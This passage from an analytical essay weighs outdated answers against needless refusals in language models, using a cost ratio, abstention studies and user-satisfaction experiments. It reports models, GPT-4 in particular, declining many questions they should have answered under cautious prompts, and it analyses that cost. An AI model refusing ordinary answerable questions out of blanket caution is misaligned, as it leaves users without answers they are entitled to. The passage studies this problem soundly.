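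Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, with an instruction to answer only if more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty is the *k* of the cost rule, since a wrong answer scores *k* points less than declining and a right one scores 1 point more. A confidence target of 80% gives a penalty of 4. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial retrieval systems, also uses a penalty of 4, but the systems receive only the questions, without the penalty or a confidence target, so their scores reflect how cautious they are by default.

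Penalising wrong answers can reverse which of two systems scores higher. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on the SimpleQA questions, with and without a check that had the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. The scores imply that GPT-5 got about 49% right and 44% wrong without the check, and 42% right and 14% wrong with it. GPT-5 therefore has higher accuracy without the check, even though the check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 7 right ones. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, the check raises GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.28.

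#### Do models follow a stated penalty?

If models followed such instructions, a developer could write the right *k* into the prompt. The four models in the *Nature* paper declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored better by declining every question.

Smaller models barely respond to changes in the required confidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90%, which is the same as raising *k* from 1 to 9, changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the stricter requirement made the models abstain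 slightly less often.

Abstention rates of 91% would look like extreme caution to anyone who didn't vary the threshold.

A developer can apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above the threshold. A stricter threshold therefore never lets through more answers. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, but not at 75%. When the correction came from a different set of questions, the results could be worse than declining every question. The method therefore needs questions with known answers that resemble the ones users will ask.

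Training can also build in a penalty. A model trained with one fixed penalty learns one fixed threshold, so some developers train a separate model for each threshold, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). The paper proposes RLEC, a training method that lets a developer adjust the confidence target without a separate decision system. Developers who use a fixed penalty can easily choose a low one by accident. For example, the rewards in *When Silence Is Golden* favoured right answers over right refusals by two to one, which amounts to a *k* of 0.5. If the only doubt was whether the question had an answer, a model trained on those rewards would do best to decline only when the chance that it had none exceeded 67%.

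### Adding a dated answer

The rule changes if the system can also give an answer with its date and a caveat, such as "Josh Shapiro was governor as of June 2026, but this may have changed." The caveat may prompt the user to check an outdated answer, but if the answer still holds, it takes a little of the user's time or makes them slightly less confident.

Suppose the dated answer costs 0.2 if the information still holds and 1 if it doesn't. These costs are assumptions, not measurements. With *k* = 4, the average costs are:

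| Reply | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | 4*p* |
| Dated answer with a caveat | 0.2(1 − *p*) + *p* = 0.2 + 0.8*p* |
| Refusal | 1 − *p* |

The dated answer is better than the plain one when 0.2 + 0.8*p* < 4*p*, which means *p* is above 6.25%. It is better than a refusal when 0.2 + 0.8*p* < 1 − *p*, which means *p* is below 44.4%. The dated answer is therefore the best of the three when *p* is between about 6% and 44%.

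For the official with the four-year term, the model should therefore give the name plainly for the first three months after its cutoff, add the date and a caveat until about 21 months, and decline after that. If it could only answer plainly or decline, it would start declining at ten months. A dated answer may be the better option in many cases that look like a choice between answering and refusing.

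A reliable search could be better than all three. If it always found the current answer, and its time and expense counted as a loss of 0.1, that loss would be smaller than the dated answer's at any *p*, and smaller than the plain answer's once *p* passed 2.5%. In practice, searches fail or return old pages, so the dated answer remains useful as a fallback.

#### When users ignore the caveat

The example depends on users heeding the caveat. Suppose an outdated answer with a caveat does 1 unit of harm to a user who heeds the caveat but the full 4 units to a user who ignores it. As more users ignore the caveat, the range in which answering with one is best shrinks quickly.

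| Users who heed the caveat | Dated answer is best for *p* between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6% and 44% |
| 75% | 8% and 31% |
| 50% | 12% and 24% |
| 25% | Never |

Below about 27%, the caveat isn't worth including at any *p*. More generally, a caveat is worth including only if it removes a larger share of the harm from outdated answers than of the value of good ones.

### The rule applied to the news test

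The rule for weighing these errors also shows when the update hint in Spangher and colleagues' news test was worth using. According to counts recovered from their tables, GPT-4 with the hint declined 74.9% of the questions it should have declined and 32.4% of those it should have answered. With the general warning, it declined 81.4% and 54.0%, respectively. Here *k* is the penalty for answering any question that GPT-4 should have declined, including those where the old sentence lacked the answer.

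Over the 510 questions, the total costs are:

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Always answer | 334*k* |
| General warning | 62*k* + 95 |
| Update hint | 84*k* + 57 |
| Always decline | 176 |

Using the hint is better than always answering if *k* is above 0.23 (57/250), and better than always declining if *k* is below 1.42 (119/84). The range is narrow because GPT-4 should have declined about two-thirds of the questions. At *k* = 4, declining every question would have been much better than using the hint.

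The general warning is not the best choice at any value of *k*. It beats the hint only if *k* is above 1.73, and at those values declining every question is better still. If the system mixed the two, declining a random 26% of the questions and using the hint for the rest, it would match the warning's 81.4% while needlessly refusing about 88 questions instead of 95. The test is built on so few sentences that a difference of seven questions is well within the noise, so the warning and the mixture may be equally good.

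#### If fewer answers are outdated

Few users ask questions of which two-thirds deserve a refusal. Suppose a fraction *π* of questions have outdated answers, and the hint's two rates stay the same. The hint then beats always answering if

*k* > (1 − *π*)/*π* × (needless refusal rate / share of outdated cases caught)

and beats always declining if

*k* < (1 − *π*)/*π* × (1 − needless refusal rate) / (1 − share of outdated cases caught)

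| Share of questions to decline | Hint beats always answering if *k* exceeds | Hint beats always declining if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 65.5% (news test) | 0.23 | 1.42 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 24 |
| 2% | 21 | 132 |

If 10% of the answers were outdated, the hint would be only slightly better than answering everything at *k* = 4, where an outdated answer is four times as bad as a needless refusal. If 2% were outdated, the hint would be better only if *k* were above 21. GPT-4's 95% and 79% refusal rates from 2023 look even worse. With 10% of the answers outdated, they would be better than always answering only if *k* were above 7.5.

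In practice, these rates would change. Everyday questions include many about plainly permanent facts, which GPT-4 would seldom decline, so its needless refusal rate would probably fall and the hint would be worth using at a lower *k*. Still, the table shows why a developer shouldn't apply a cautious prompt to every question. A classifier that needs little compute could pick out the questions whose answers can change. If 2% of all answers are outdated but 10% of the answers to those questions are, using the hint only for that group would be worthwhile at a much lower *k*.

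### What accuracy and F1 hide

A single score has a value of *k* built in, usually unstated. The share of right choices counts both errors equally, which means *k* = 1. F1 for declining is harder to interpret because it ignores good answers. The table shows both scores for the news test and for a case with the same rates but 10% of questions outdated.

| Policy | Right choices, news test | F1 for declining, news test | Right choices, 10% outdated | F1 for declining, 10% outdated |
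|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 34.5% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| General warning | 69.2% | 77.6% | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| Update hint | 72.4% | 78.0% | 68.3% | 32.1% |
| Always decline | 65.5% | 79.1% | 10.0% | 18.2% |

On the news test, F1 gives the top rank to a system that declines every question. When 10% of the questions are outdated, the share of right choices puts a system that never declines far ahead of the others. The hint and the general warning score similarly on both measures on the news test, although the hint gave 38 fewer needless refusals and 22 more bad answers. That exchange is worthwhile only if *k* is below 1.73, and a reader who sees only 72.4% and 69.2% can't tell that there was an exchange.

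A study of abstention should publish the four counts so that readers can calculate the total penalty for any *k* and any share of outdated answers. It should include always answering and always declining as baselines, because the general warning's scores look respectable even though one of these baselines or the hint always does better. If a method produces a score, the study should report the counts at several thresholds.

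Moon recommends reporting three things when a test states its scoring rule: how often the model declines, whether its decisions change with the stated threshold, and which questions it answers. The measured refusal rate also depends on how a study identifies refusals. In Moon's test without the "I abstain" line, about 13% of replies declined in the first sentence, and another 8% declined later or only implied a refusal. Counting only explicit refusals in the first sentence would miss the second group.

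Developers often can't quantify how bad each kind of error is. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) suggests instead limiting how often a classifier may reject. A developer could allow needless refusals on at most 5% of questions whose answers still hold, then choose the method that catches the most outdated answers within that limit. This avoids choosing a value of *k* directly, but the 5% limit still implies one.

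### What refusals cost users

The best evidence on users' reactions comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with prepared replies. Some people saw only answers, half of them right and half wrong. For others, two or four of the replies were refusals.

People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Refusals without an explanation averaged about 1.2. Wrong answers scored well above refusals and only about 0.75 points below right answers, even though people rated the wrong answers as less accurate. If satisfaction were the right way to score replies, *k* would be negative and a system should never decline.

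The experiment probably doesn't give the right measure for weighing an outdated answer against a needless refusal. The participants didn't choose the questions and had nothing to lose if an answer was wrong, whereas an outdated answer can send a user to a building that has closed. The wrong answers were also invented for the experiment, and an outdated answer may be harder to spot because it was once true and the user may remember it.

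People also rated the answers of a system that sometimes declined as no more accurate than those of one that never did. This weakens one argument for caution, that users will learn to rely on a system that declines when it doesn't have a reliable answer. But the refusals didn't lower people's overall rating of the system, so a few refusals may do less lasting damage than the low scores suggest.

Explaining refusals made users more satisfied with them when refusals were rare. When two of 18 replies were refusals, adding that the system had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals (22%), satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. GPT-4 declined unchanged questions far more often than that in 2023, so a good explanation probably wouldn't have made users much more satisfied with that prompt's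 refusals. However, none of the explanations mentioned outdated information, and a user may find "this may have changed since June" more reasonable than "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information."

People who especially dislike uncertainty gave lower overall ratings to systems that refused to answer, and were also somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Removing refusals to please these users would expose them to errors they are less likely than others to notice.

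Training can also encourage models to answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the people whose preferences developers use to train models are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Training a model on such preferences and then judging it on accuracy both favor giving the old answer without a caveat.

### Do caveats work?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether users heed caveats. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues found that people who saw expressions of uncertainty, particularly first-person ones, relied less on wrong answers to medical questions and gave more accurate answers themselves. But Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people rely heavily on a model's answers whether or not it marks them as certain.

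Both results could be true of different users. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), many participants checked medical answers even without uncertainty information because they knew that models make mistakes, while others trusted the model. Some who saw certainty values complained that they couldn't tell where the values came from. A date avoids that problem because anyone can understand "as of June 2026" and judge how much may have changed since.

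Users may also grow used to disclaimers and stop reading them. If a model adds the same caveat to every answer, users can't tell from it which answers to check. If 2% of answers are outdated, a user who checked every answer would find nothing wrong with 98 out of 100. That user could reasonably stop checking, but would then risk relying on the two outdated answers.

The caveats that models add unprompted are only slightly more informative than a caveat on every answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%. Using hedging to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Users would lose little by ignoring these hedges and would often be misled if they took an unhedged answer to be reliable.

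Habituation to repeated disclaimers is a reasonable concern, but these studies didn't measure it because they didn't follow people over months. The fading benefit of explanations in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues is consistent with habituation, but the experiment compared two groups over 18 questions and didn't show that anyone's attention declined. If people do habituate, update predictions are more useful for deciding where to put caveats than for deciding when to refuse, because leaving caveats off stable facts makes the remaining ones more noticeable.

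### How the stakes change *k*

Kalai and colleagues note that making up an expansion of an acronym does less harm than giving a wrong capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidance, as they describe it, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking implies that *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is above zero, but *k* could be 0.1 or 100. In their 2025 paper, they say that basing the ideal penalty on real harms is impractical because the harms vary with the problem, the application and the users.

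Chow's rule can handle such differences if the penalty for declining varies from case to case, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*. A more serious subject doesn't always call for a higher *k*, because *k* is a ratio and a serious subject can make a refusal more harmful as well as an outdated answer. The values below are illustrations, not estimates from data.

| Situation | Possible *k* | Decline if *p* exceeds |
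|---|---|---|
| A quiz fan asks who holds a sports record | 1 | 50% |
| A lawyer asks whether a court decision is still good law | 49 | 2% |
| A pharmacist asks for the maximum dose of a drug | 99 | 1% |
| A bystander asks how to give first aid before an ambulance arrives | 0.5 | 67% |

The lawyer and the pharmacist can look up the answer in a few minutes, so a refusal does them little harm, while an outdated answer could lose a case or injure a patient. The bystander has no time to look anything up. Last year's first-aid advice is probably still better than none, even if some details of the guidelines have changed, so a needless refusal may be the worse error. But *k* would be high again if someone asked which roads are open during a wildfire, because an hour-old answer could be fatal.

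The user's situation matters as much as the subject. A patient without easy access to a doctor may have nowhere else to ask the pharmacist's question, which makes a refusal more harmful. A dated answer with directions to a current source could serve such users better than either a confident dose or a flat refusal. But a caveat still leaves some risk. If *k* were 20 and an answer with a caveat carried a loss of 5 when outdated and the same loss of 0.2 when the information still holds, the dated answer would be best only for *p* between about 1% and 14%.
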